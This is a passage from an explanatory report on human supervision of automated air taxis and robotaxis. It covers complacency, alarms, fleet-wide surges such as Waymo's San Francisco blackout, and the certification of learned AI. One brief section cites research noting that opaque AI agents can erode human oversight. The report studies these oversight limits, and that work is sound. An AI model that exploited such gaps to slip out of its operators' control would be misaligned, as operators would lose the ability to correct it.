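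Surprises might also take longer to notice from the ground. A pilot in a cockpit can sometimes hear the engines slow down or feel the nose drop. A supervisor on the ground has none of these cues, and Sarter and Woods warned in 1993 that designers were already removing some from cockpits, including throttles that move by themselves. Pilots may often discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour, but a supervisor can do so only by looking at the right aircraft on the screen. On the Asiana flight, all three pilots in the cockpit missed the mode change, and Wisk plans to have one person watch three aircraft.

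Wisk's design could avoid some of these problems. Its supervisors cannot move the throttles or fly the aircraft by hand, so they could not switch off the speed control by accident as the Asiana pilot did. The aircraft also follow a more predictable sequence than an airliner, so they may need fewer modes. Because all three aircraft would run the same software, a supervisor would need to learn only one set of rules.

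The Dutch survey gives a rough idea of how often a supervisor might be surprised. If an airline pilot flies 700 hours a year, three surprises a year amount to one every 233 flight hours. At the same rate, a supervisor whose three air taxis fly a combined 21 hours per shift would be surprised about once every 11 shifts, or 21 times a year. Simpler automation could lower that number, but air taxis' frequent take-offs and landings could raise it.

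Alerting the supervisor to every mode change would not be a good solution. If three aircraft made a total of nine flights an hour, with eight mode changes per flight, the supervisor would get an alert every 50 seconds, nearly always for something expected. Only alerts for unexpected changes would be useful, and the software has no direct way to identify which changes the supervisor did not expect.

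## Why do people miss failures in automation that usually works?

People who watch reliable automation see few failures, so they look for them less and get out of practice at handling them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and cockpits. Engineers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people monitor automation badly and lose the skills they need to take over.

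### Out of practice

Automation usually hands over control because something is wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual at that moment. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new operating level with a few smooth adjustments. An operator who has spent months only watching tends to overshoot and correct, and may not know whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from the last correction.

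Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Air taxi flights in Boeing's plan last half an hour at most, so a supervisor who takes over a colleague's aircraft in an emergency could not prepare this way.

Wisk's supervisors cannot fly the aircraft by hand, so they have no flying skills to lose. But they can overrule the software's choice of landing site in an emergency, and they would rarely practise that on real flights. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the most training, because operators get so little practice in normal work.

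Short breaks from a task seem to do little harm. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) found no lasting drop in performance when people took back a task that software had done for ten minutes. Bainbridge worried about much longer periods, and about later generations of operators who had never done the work by hand.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

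People struggle to keep their attention on a display where almost nothing changes. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and to respond when it made a double jump. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second. The miss rate rose only slightly over the remaining hour of the test.

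Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's work, claimed that even highly motivated people cannot watch such a display effectively for more than about half an hour. Her claim is a little too strong, since Mackworth's participants were still catching nearly three quarters of the jumps at the end of the test. But they had a jump to find every few minutes, while a supervisor might work for years without seeing a particular serious fault.

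Giving people something to do does not necessarily keep them attentive. Plants sometimes made operators write down readings at regular intervals, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

She also described a problem that attention alone cannot solve. If a company installs a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than a person, the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. The same difficulty applies to learned agents. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) warns that having an operator does not guarantee human oversight, partly because agents are opaque and can leave less time to intervene.

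### Complacency

Researchers call it "complacency" when people don't check automation closely enough because it seems to be working. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while software monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions that the software missed.

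The software caught the same share of malfunctions throughout for some participants and alternated between high and low reliability every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the consistent software were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed.

The 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues gives more detail on an early version with 24 people. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes, and the software caught 14 of them at its high setting and nine at its low setting. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a gauge had moved. People whose software alternated between the settings were soon catching more than 80 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, while the detection rate of the others stayed low. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20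 minutes, the others improved but still did not catch up.

People whose software always caught nine malfunctions did no worse than those whose software always caught 14. Whether the software's reliability varied mattered more than how high it was. The researchers suggested that people quickly decide how good the automation is and then stop questioning that judgement, unless they see its reliability change. The experiment was small, though, and even the better software missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, so it doesn't show what happens with automation that almost never fails.

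In the 1993 experiment, people who had no other task caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people who also had to steer and manage fuel missed them because their attention was elsewhere. A remote supervisor could miss failures for the same reason, since diverting one air taxi leaves less attention for the other two.

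In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, people did two tasks by hand while software did a third. The researchers asked them to note any odd behaviour by the software and report it afterwards. Participants reported 50 per cent of the deviations in steering, 40 per cent of those in gauge monitoring and 25 per cent of those in fuel management, the most complex task. They may have noticed others and forgotten them, but forgetting is also a problem for someone watching several vehicles.

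### More automation, worse recovery

Bainbridge's argument suggests that people should recover less well from a failure when the automation had been doing more of the work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which they defend in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, such as software that points out a problem and software that also chooses the response.

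They measured the relationship with Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. A tau of +1 means the measure rose with every increase in automation, −1 means it fell with every increase, and 0 means there was no consistent relationship.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
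| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore helped in routine conditions and reduced workload, but people were less aware of the situation and coped worse after a failure. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The correlations describe how consistently the results pointed in one direction, so −0.34 does not mean people performed 34 per cent worse.

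The pattern was much stronger in six experiments comparing software that only gathered or analysed information with software that helped choose or carry out an action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery, but only two of the six measured recovery, so the second figure is much less certain than it looks. People may understand a situation better when they have to choose the response themselves. Wisk's aircraft would choose and carry out most actions themselves, which puts them in the riskier group.

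Most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing simplified tasks. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019) tested the idea with licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. It found no effect of automation on workload or on how well crews handled failures, and situation awareness improved with more automation.

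Wickens and colleagues replied that this was a poor test because a plant valve had failed to close while the automation kept working, including the software that guided crews through their procedures. They also objected that the study measured situation awareness by asking crews which readings were important instead of what the readings were. Each condition had only eight crews, too few to rule out a modest effect. Crews reported feeling less involved when there was more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning answered these criticisms in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

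An air taxi supervisor could face both kinds of failure. If a motor breaks and the software reports it correctly, more automation should help, as it may have in the nuclear simulator. If the software misreads the battery, the supervisor faces the kind of failure the meta-analysis covers. The evidence for harm in that case is fairly consistent in the laboratory, but researchers haven't settled how large the effect is among trained professionals.

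### False alarms and missed alarms

Alarms can fail by sounding when nothing is wrong or by staying silent when something is. Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means carrying on with other work when it doesn't.

False alarms damage compliance, the supervisor's readiness to act on a warning. After nine false battery warnings, a supervisor may finish another task before looking at the tenth. Missed alarms damage reliance, or trust that no warning means no problem, so a supervisor whose software once failed to report a draining battery may start checking every battery by eye. That takes time from other aircraft, though it could catch the next failure.

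In practice, the two effects overlap. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley found in 2007 that false alarms made people slower to trust the system both when it sounded an alarm and when it didn't, whereas misses seemed to affect only their trust when no alarm sounded. False alarms also harmed overall performance more than misses did.

A more sensitive detector misses fewer faults but produces more false alarms. If faults are rare, most alarms can be false even with a good detector. Suppose one flight in 1,000 has a serious fault, and the detector catches 99 per cent of faults but also sounds on 1 per cent of normal flights. In 1,000 flights, it would produce about one real alarm and ten false ones. A supervisor handling 63 flights a day would get, on average, about two false alarms every three days and one real alarm every 16 days. Even if the detector sounded on only 0.1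 per cent of normal flights, about half of all alarms would be false.

### Trust that spreads between aircraft

Unreliable automation can also make people distrust other automation that works perfectly. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people monitored two gauges while steering in a simulated drone mission. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to form one overall impression from their experience of both aids instead of judging each separately, a pattern called system-wide trust.

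With only two gauges, one unreliable aid was half of the system. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes later experiments with four and eight gauges. One unreliable aid in eight still lowered trust in the others, and false alarms had a stronger effect than misses.

The same researchers also ran two online surveys. In one, 94 people imagined an airline flight, and those who read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake reported less trust in unrelated equipment such as the autopilot and landing gear. The other found a similar effect among 120 people who imagined driving a rental car, some with a faulty low-fuel light. These surveys are weaker evidence than the gauge experiments, because people could report distrust without having to decide where to look, as a supervisor must.

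In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, Jackson (2026) tested a task closer to a supervisor's job. Participants monitored two drones flying to their destinations while managing an automated collision avoidance aid. They trusted and used a perfectly reliable drone less when it was paired with an unreliable one.

*Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) still described it as unresolved whether people who use several automated systems together judge each one separately. If they don't, a supervisor of three air taxis might average their reliability. If one aircraft's warnings were 70 per cent reliable and the other two's were perfect, the supervisor would treat all three as 90 per cent reliable, and would check the first too little and the other two too much.

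Unnecessary checks could also reduce the number of aircraft one person can handle. In the earlier fan-out example, checking each aircraft after two minutes instead of ten cut the estimate from 11 aircraft to three. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse. The operators still made all the decisions themselves, and checking the computer only added to their work.

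Losing trust in the whole fleet is sometimes reasonable, though. Identical air taxis run the same software, so a programming error in one is probably in all of them, whereas a worn sensor may affect only one aircraft. The supervisor would need to know the cause of the fault to decide whether to worry about the others, but may not find out until the flight is over.

### The reliability dilemma

More reliable automation can leave an aircraft alone for longer, which raises the fan-out and lets a company give each supervisor more aircraft. But if supervisors become less likely to notice failures as those become rarer, some of the safety benefit disappears. The number of failures they miss is

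missed failures = all failures × (1 − share detected).

Suppose a fleet has 100 failures a year and its supervisors catch 90 per cent of them, so they miss ten. Engineers then make the automation ten times more reliable, which cuts failures to ten a year, but the supervisors now catch only 40 per cent of them, so they still miss six.

| Situation | Failures a year | Share detected | Missed failures |
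|---|---|---|---|
| Original automation | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Ten times fewer failures, same detection | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| Ten times fewer failures, worse detection | 10 | 40% | 6 |
| Half as many failures, worse detection | 50 | 40% | 30 |

The tenfold improvement still makes the fleet safer, but missed failures fall by only 40 per cent. A company that assumed detection would stay the same would expect one missed failure a year and get six. A smaller improvement could do harm. If engineers halved the number of failures and detection dropped by the same amount as before, missed failures would triple.

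The 90 and 40 per cent figures are only illustrations, but people do miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage scans. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. The total number of missed tools still fell nearly twelvefold, because there were one-fiftieth as many tools to find.

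In the 1992 complacency experiment, by contrast, people caught about the same share of failures whether their software was more or less reliable. If that held for air taxis, halving the number of failures would also halve the number people miss. But both systems in the experiment failed often, so the baggage result is probably a better guide to rare failures, although searching a still image is quite different from supervising a flight.

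Automation is still worth making more reliable despite the dilemma, because passengers in the tenfold example face fewer failures and fewer missed failures. But the dilemma is a reason not to count on supervisors as a backup. The original supervisors caught 90 failures a year, while the later ones catch four. They may catch even fewer if the company also gives each of them more aircraft because the automation has improved.

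### When supervisors can rely on alerts

Air taxi companies can reply that software can watch the aircraft all the time and alert a supervisor only when something needs attention. Bainbridge thought people could not do this sort of monitoring, so she recommended alarms with sound, and "alarms on alarms" if necessary. In NASA's 2018 trial, pilots with five drones responded well to traffic alerts but fell far behind on tasks that had no alerts.

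*Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2014) found, with ten pilots in a simulator, that an alert has to be noticeable. In one situation, the aircraft was flying level near its maximum speed when the autopilot began to climb to slow it down. A red number on the main display signalled the change, but eight pilots did not notice, and the climb created a risk of collision with another aircraft. Later, the aircraft went too fast, the autopilot disconnected and a speed alarm sounded. All ten pilots noticed a problem. The sound may not be the whole explanation, because all ten also noticed a third conflict signalled only on the display. By then, they might have been watching more carefully.

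Pilots who noticed a problem did not always understand it or respond correctly. Three of the ten mishandled the second situation, and only one reported understanding what the autopilot did in the third. The speed alarm also suppressed the warning that the autopilot was off, because the system could not play both at once. An air taxi alert would need to identify the aircraft and the problem clearly enough for a supervisor who had been looking at another aircraft.

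The software must also be able to detect the failure. If an air taxi uses the same faulty sensor to estimate its battery charge and to trigger the low-battery alert, the alert won't sound as the battery drains. A separate measurement of the power used since take-off could reveal the error. Alerts offer little protection against failures that nobody knows how to detect, and such failures may be more common with agents trained by machine learning.

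Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose one of an air taxi's motors gradually loses power and the software speeds up the others. The aircraft stays on course, so an alert based only on its path would not sound until the other motors could no longer compensate. An alert based on the motors' speeds could sound much earlier. Bainbridge wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously" and recommended monitoring for such unusual changes.

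Finally, the supervisor needs enough time to respond. A slow battery leak might leave several minutes to compare landing sites, but a sudden loss of control would not. Bainbridge said the response to failures that develop within seconds must be automatic. She thought engineers should not build a plant if they could not make that response reliable and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

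## What happens when several vehicles need help at once?

A supervisor can have plenty of free time over a whole shift and still have far too much to do for ten minutes of it. Suppose three air taxis keep a supervisor busy for 30 per cent of a seven-hour shift. If all three had to divert during the same ten minutes, that figure would hardly change, but two would have to wait for attention.

How often several aircraft need help at once depends largely on whether their problems have separate causes. A worn motor affects one aircraft, while a thunderstorm over the city may force all three to find another place to land. The storm creates common-cause demand, in which one event makes many vehicles need help at the same time.

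### The arithmetic of overlap

Suppose each of three aircraft needs help in 2 per cent of five-minute periods, independently of the others. The chance that two or more need it in the same period is

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12 per cent.

The first term covers the three possible pairs, and the second covers all three aircraft together. A supervisor would face an overlap about once every 70 hours, or every ten shifts.

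Now add a shared event, such as a storm or a closed landing site, that strikes in 0.5 per cent of periods and affects all three aircraft. The chance of an overlap becomes

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.0062, or 0.62 per cent.

With the shared event, overlaps are about five times as common and happen roughly every other shift. All three aircraft would need help at once every two or three shifts, compared with about once in six years of shifts if all problems were independent.

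The difference barely shows in the average workload, because the shared event raises the number of requests by only about a quarter. Shared events can also leave that number unchanged. In the last row of the table, each aircraft needs help exactly as often as in the first row, but shared problems replace some of the independent ones.

| Causes of problems | Each aircraft needs help | Two or more need it together | All three need it together |
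|---|---|---|---|
| Independent only | 2% of periods | 0.12% | 0.0008% |
| Independent, plus a shared event | 2.5% | 0.62% | 0.5% |
| Fewer independent, plus a shared event | 2% | 0.57% | 0.5% |

A company that recorded only how often its aircraft needed help could not distinguish the first fleet from the third. Yet problems in the third fleet overlap as often as they would among six aircraft with independent problems.

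The queue model of radio calls assumes that calls arrive independently, so it is unreliable when one event prompts several aircraft to call at once. If 12 aircraft call at the same time and each call takes 14 seconds, the last one waits more than two and a half minutes, even if the pilot was idle beforehand. Diversions would take longer than calls. If each of three aircraft needed two minutes of a supervisor's time, the third would wait four minutes.

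*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) models remote centres as queues in which work arrives in batches. In its example, the batch comes from a single driverless car. Software simulates several situations the car might be about to meet and sends each one to a different person. The paper bases the number of staff on the probability that tasks exceed the centre's capacity, and increases it in proportion to batch size. It finds that such a centre would still be much more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car. But it also names disasters as a source of large batches, and a disaster could produce a task for every vehicle in a city.

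### Waymo's remote assistants

The most complete real example comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In February 2026 it had 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one person for every 43 cars, but no one supervises 43 cars at once, because the agents don't watch particular groups of cars or any car continuously.

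When a car is uncertain how to proceed, it sends a request. Software passes the request to a free human agent with the right training, who might answer a question about the scene or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car can use or reject the advice, and the agent is then free to take another request. Waymo wrote in a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) that an exchange typically lasts seconds and the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent replies.

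Waymo rejects a comparison with airline dispatchers, who follow a flight from beginning to end. An air taxi supervisor's job differs even more, because Boeing's plan makes the supervisor legally responsible for each flight. Waymo's figures therefore do not support giving one person 43 air taxis, or even four.

The number of requests that agents can answer matters more than the number of cars. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer at most 8,400 an hour, or 2.8 per car. That might be plenty when the cars need help at different times.

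### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a blackout across nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car first asks a human agent to confirm that it can go and waits for the answer.

Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator, that this worked without notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above their usual level. Agents took longer to reply, and some cars sat at dark junctions on streets that were already congested. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and began parking the cars or calling them back to the depot.

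The city's account, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), shows what happened to emergency crews in the meantime:

- At about 2:20 pm, firefighters arriving at the substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to let other crews in.
- A stalled Waymo car stopped an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 pm. Staff called Waymo's emergency hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
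- At 5:32 pm, the fire department sent crews to a fire near Grant Avenue, and a Waymo car blocked one of them. A dispatcher who called Waymo about it was still on hold at 5:53.

Suspending the service didn't clear the streets at once. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm. It eventually identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed for 41 minutes. The city thinks these figures are too low because its staff were too busy to record everything, but it also says the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

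Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, by Waymo's count, and after more than 96 per cent of them the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

The timing of the requests may have mattered more than their total number. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. If every crossing had produced a request, 70 agents had been on duty, and the requests had come evenly over the six hours before the suspension, each agent would have had about 17 an hour. The agents also had cars in other cities to help, and Waymo hasn't said how many were working that evening. Still, an average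 of one short request every three and a half minutes suggests that timing caused much of the backlog. Waymo attributes the backlog to a "concentrated spike" in requests.

Some Waymo cars were also blocking others, as the law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out soon afterwards. A car stuck behind a waiting car may have to request help too, so one slow answer can add more requests to the backlog. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculated that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral well beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Staff might need to free a particular car first to release the others, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

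The blackout added to the work of nearly everyone who might have helped. San Francisco's emergency dispatchers received about 40 per cent more calls than on an average day, and the fire department received 58 per cent more. Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers also made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totalling more than two and a half hours. One call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Waymo had also lost power at some of its own facilities.

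Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings, whose drone experiments helped correct the fan-out formula, thought Waymo should have anticipated it. "This is not an edge case," she said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. "California loses power all the time."

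### What Waymo changed

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller. After the blackout, it reduced the need for them. Staff can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars there the reason the traffic lights are dark. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told a city hearing in March that in such cases the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

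This change addresses the cause of the surge, which adding human agents would not have done. But it means cars cross some dark junctions without a person's confirmation, so their software has to be good enough to decide when to cross. Waymo also added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. On the day of the blackout, nearly an hour passed between the surge and the suspension.

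The company told the hearing that it had trained its hotline staff further and set up a system for prioritizing problems. It declined to give the ratio of agents to cars or say when it would have more capacity, according to SFCTA.

Waymo tried a different response during a storm on November 18, 2026. It reduced its fleet in advance based on the forecast, then paused its Bay Area service at about 11 am (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Having fewer cars on the road limits how many can need help at once, but this only works for events that someone can forecast.

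### Senator Markey's investigation

Outsiders can't tell how close other robotaxi companies are to a similar overload. In February 2026, Senator Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to disclose how often people intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo also withheld its ratio of remote assistance agents to vehicles as confidential business information.

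The companies were more open about who does the work. About half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence instead of an American one. No other company uses agents abroad. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort, whereas Waymo's agents normally only give advice. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 but about 6 per cent now, because its cars have become better at getting around them.

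Markey's report also criticises differences in latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent. Waymo gave typical figures of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, while May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. These delays could matter when a scene changes quickly, but they are tiny compared with the minutes that cars waited in San Francisco. The number of requests per hour and the longest waits would be more useful for understanding a surge, but the companies did not publish them.

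Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. His report contrasts these assurances with a case that the NTSB is examining. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without hurting anyone.

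The NTSB's investigation was still preliminary in March and had not determined a cause. Markey asked whether the agent held an American licence, but the agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing can't explain this mistake. The case also shows a limit to the companies' assurance. A car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist in the way, but when it requests help because it can't determine something confidently, it can't easily reject the agent's answer. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the agent was overloaded. But if agents hurry when a queue builds up, wrong answers could become more common just when many cars depend on them.

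On March 31, Markey urged the federal road safety regulator to investigate remote assistance across the industry, and his office said he would introduce a bill to set standards for it.

### A car can stop, but an air taxi has to land

Robotaxi companies can run with relatively few human agents partly because a car can stop if nobody answers. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if a remote specialist doesn't respond. Waymo's cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact.

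Stopping is not always safe, as the delayed ambulance shows. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably shouldn't count as highly automated. On March 31, 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu froze at the same time in Wuhan, some on overpasses and elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). But a stopped car uses little energy while it waits, so sending more people to help can eventually solve the problem, even if they arrive late.

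An air taxi uses battery power while it waits to land. Suppose a vertiport closes while 12 air taxis are flying to it, and the nearest alternative has two pads. If each aircraft occupies a pad for three minutes before ground staff can tow it away, the last two cannot land until 15 minutes after the first two. In that time, an aircraft cruising at 110 knots flies about 32 miles, roughly a third of the range that Wisk lists for Gen 6.

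More supervisors would not shorten this queue, because the aircraft are waiting for landing pads. The operator would have to keep other landing sites free beforehand or put fewer aircraft in the air.

Wisk's software can choose where to divert an aircraft without waiting for a supervisor, but 12 aircraft with the same software and similar positions might all choose the same two pads, even though each choice could be sensible on its own. A person or other software would have to divide the landing sites among all the aircraft in the area, including those of other companies.

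### Events that could affect a whole fleet

| Event | Aircraft affected | Why supervisors would become busy |
|---|---|---|
| Lost data link | All those using the failed network or ground station | They cannot send commands and must contact controllers about each flight |
| Lost satellite navigation | All those in the area of interference | They must check whether each aircraft still knows its position accurately enough to land |
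| Bad weather | Those in one region | Many flights need new routes or landing sites |
| Closed landing site | Those heading for it, and any that planned to use it as an alternative | Diverted aircraft compete for the remaining pads |
| Software fault | Possibly every aircraft with that version, in any city | The same problem appears in many places, and automatic responses may be faulty too |

A lost data link is unusual because it gives supervisors more work while removing their main way of doing it. Boeing's lost-link procedure, which has the supervisor contact the air traffic controller, is reasonable for one aircraft with a broken radio. But if a ground station failure cut off 30 aircraft, controllers might get 30 such calls while handling their normal traffic.

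Weather is easier to plan for than a software fault, which may come without warning. Forecasts usually give some notice of a storm, and a storm doesn't affect other cities. Police in Wuhan blamed a "system failure" for the frozen robotaxis (Reuters, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*). In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some had entered closed motorway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

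These events can also occur together. A storm might both close a vertiport and interrupt the data link, so adding up the separate probabilities would make the worst combinations look rarer than they are.

### Sharing supervisors across a fleet

Sharing staff works very well when problems are independent. Suppose four supervisors oversee 12 aircraft, each aircraft needs help in 2 per cent of five-minute periods, and each problem occupies one supervisor for the whole period. If each supervisor can help only three assigned aircraft, at least one supervisor will face two or more problems at once about every 18 hours. If any supervisor can help any aircraft, an aircraft has to wait only when at least five need help at once, which would happen about once in four years of round-the-clock operation.

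Now suppose a shared event affects all 12 aircraft in 0.5 per cent of periods, or about once every 17 hours. Four supervisors can help four aircraft, and the other eight have to wait, whether or not the supervisors share the fleet.

If problems are independent, a fleet of 100 aircraft has an average of two needing help at any time, and the number typically varies by about 1.4 either way. With 10,000 aircraft, the average is 200 and the typical variation is 14. The variation falls from 70 per cent of the average to 7 per cent, so a company can safely keep far fewer spare staff in proportion to its work. But an event that affects every aircraft still produces 10,000 requests, and a centre staffed for 200, with a small margin, could handle only a small fraction of them.

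Sharing supervisors between cities helps with local events. If a storm closes a vertiport in Miami, supervisors in Los Angeles may be free to take over some of the flights, provided they know the local routes and landing sites. Boeing's suggestion that each supervisor work within one air traffic controller's block of airspace would have the opposite effect, because it would expose all three of a supervisor's aircraft to the same storm. Sharing supervisors wouldn't help much with a software fault that affected every city.

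The alternative is to reduce the demand for help. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and can make fewer robotaxis available if necessary, according to its letter to Markey. An air taxi company could likewise stop new departures as soon as requests for help began to rise. Aircraft already in the air would still need landing pads, and with flights of half an hour or less, most would need one within 30 minutes.

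## How do the failures of learned agents differ?

Wisk's aircraft flies itself but is not a learned agent. In *Your Questions, Answered*, Wisk says that the aircraft "does not use artificial intelligence or machine learning". Its software follows rules that engineers wrote, as do the autopilots in the research on mode errors. Limits that come from human attention should therefore carry over from aviation to AI agents, but limits that come from how the machine fails may not.

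Wisk starts with the autopilots, navigation and flight management systems that airliners already use. It says in *Creating a New Role in Aviation* that it adds "hierarchical, decision-making logic" to get "predictable, deterministic outcomes", meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output. If a landing site closed, such software might go down a fixed list of alternatives and reject each one that was out of range or had no free pad, so it would choose the same site whenever the conditions were the same. Wisk's chief financial officer told Congress in *Written Testimony of Tyler Painter* (2025) that the aircraft would at first fly only pre-determined routes, which reduces the number of situations engineers have to foresee.

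Predictable software can still be wrong. MCAS followed written rules when it pushed down the nose of the Lion Air 737. A lawsuit alleges that Wisk, to meet a deadline, cut software testing that the FAA required, then fired the manager who reported the cuts internally (Popa, 2026, *Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit*). If that is true, the software may still contain faults that the tests would have found.

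### Machine learning in certified aircraft

Regulators have so far been willing to consider machine learning mainly for less critical jobs. Engineers give each aircraft system a design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. EASA will initially exclude machine learning from levels A and B, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer). It will also accept only offline supervised learning, in which a system trains on examples with known answers and stops learning before it enters service. Software that keeps an air taxi in the air would almost certainly be level A or B.

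The FAA decides case by case. One early project is a Collins Aerospace tool that uses a small neural network instead of a slower calculation to recommend a cruising altitude. The tool is a level D system, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Machine learning also helped develop the risk models in ACAS X, the newest standard for collision avoidance systems, according to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*.

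The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Engineers can test each version of a learned system before anyone uses it. They can't do that with a system that changes during a flight, so the FAA treats learning AI as a research topic. Many AI agents fall between the two. Their underlying model may stay fixed while they keep notes between tasks, and Richard and colleagues point out that an agent with such a memory is not the same system from one week to the next.

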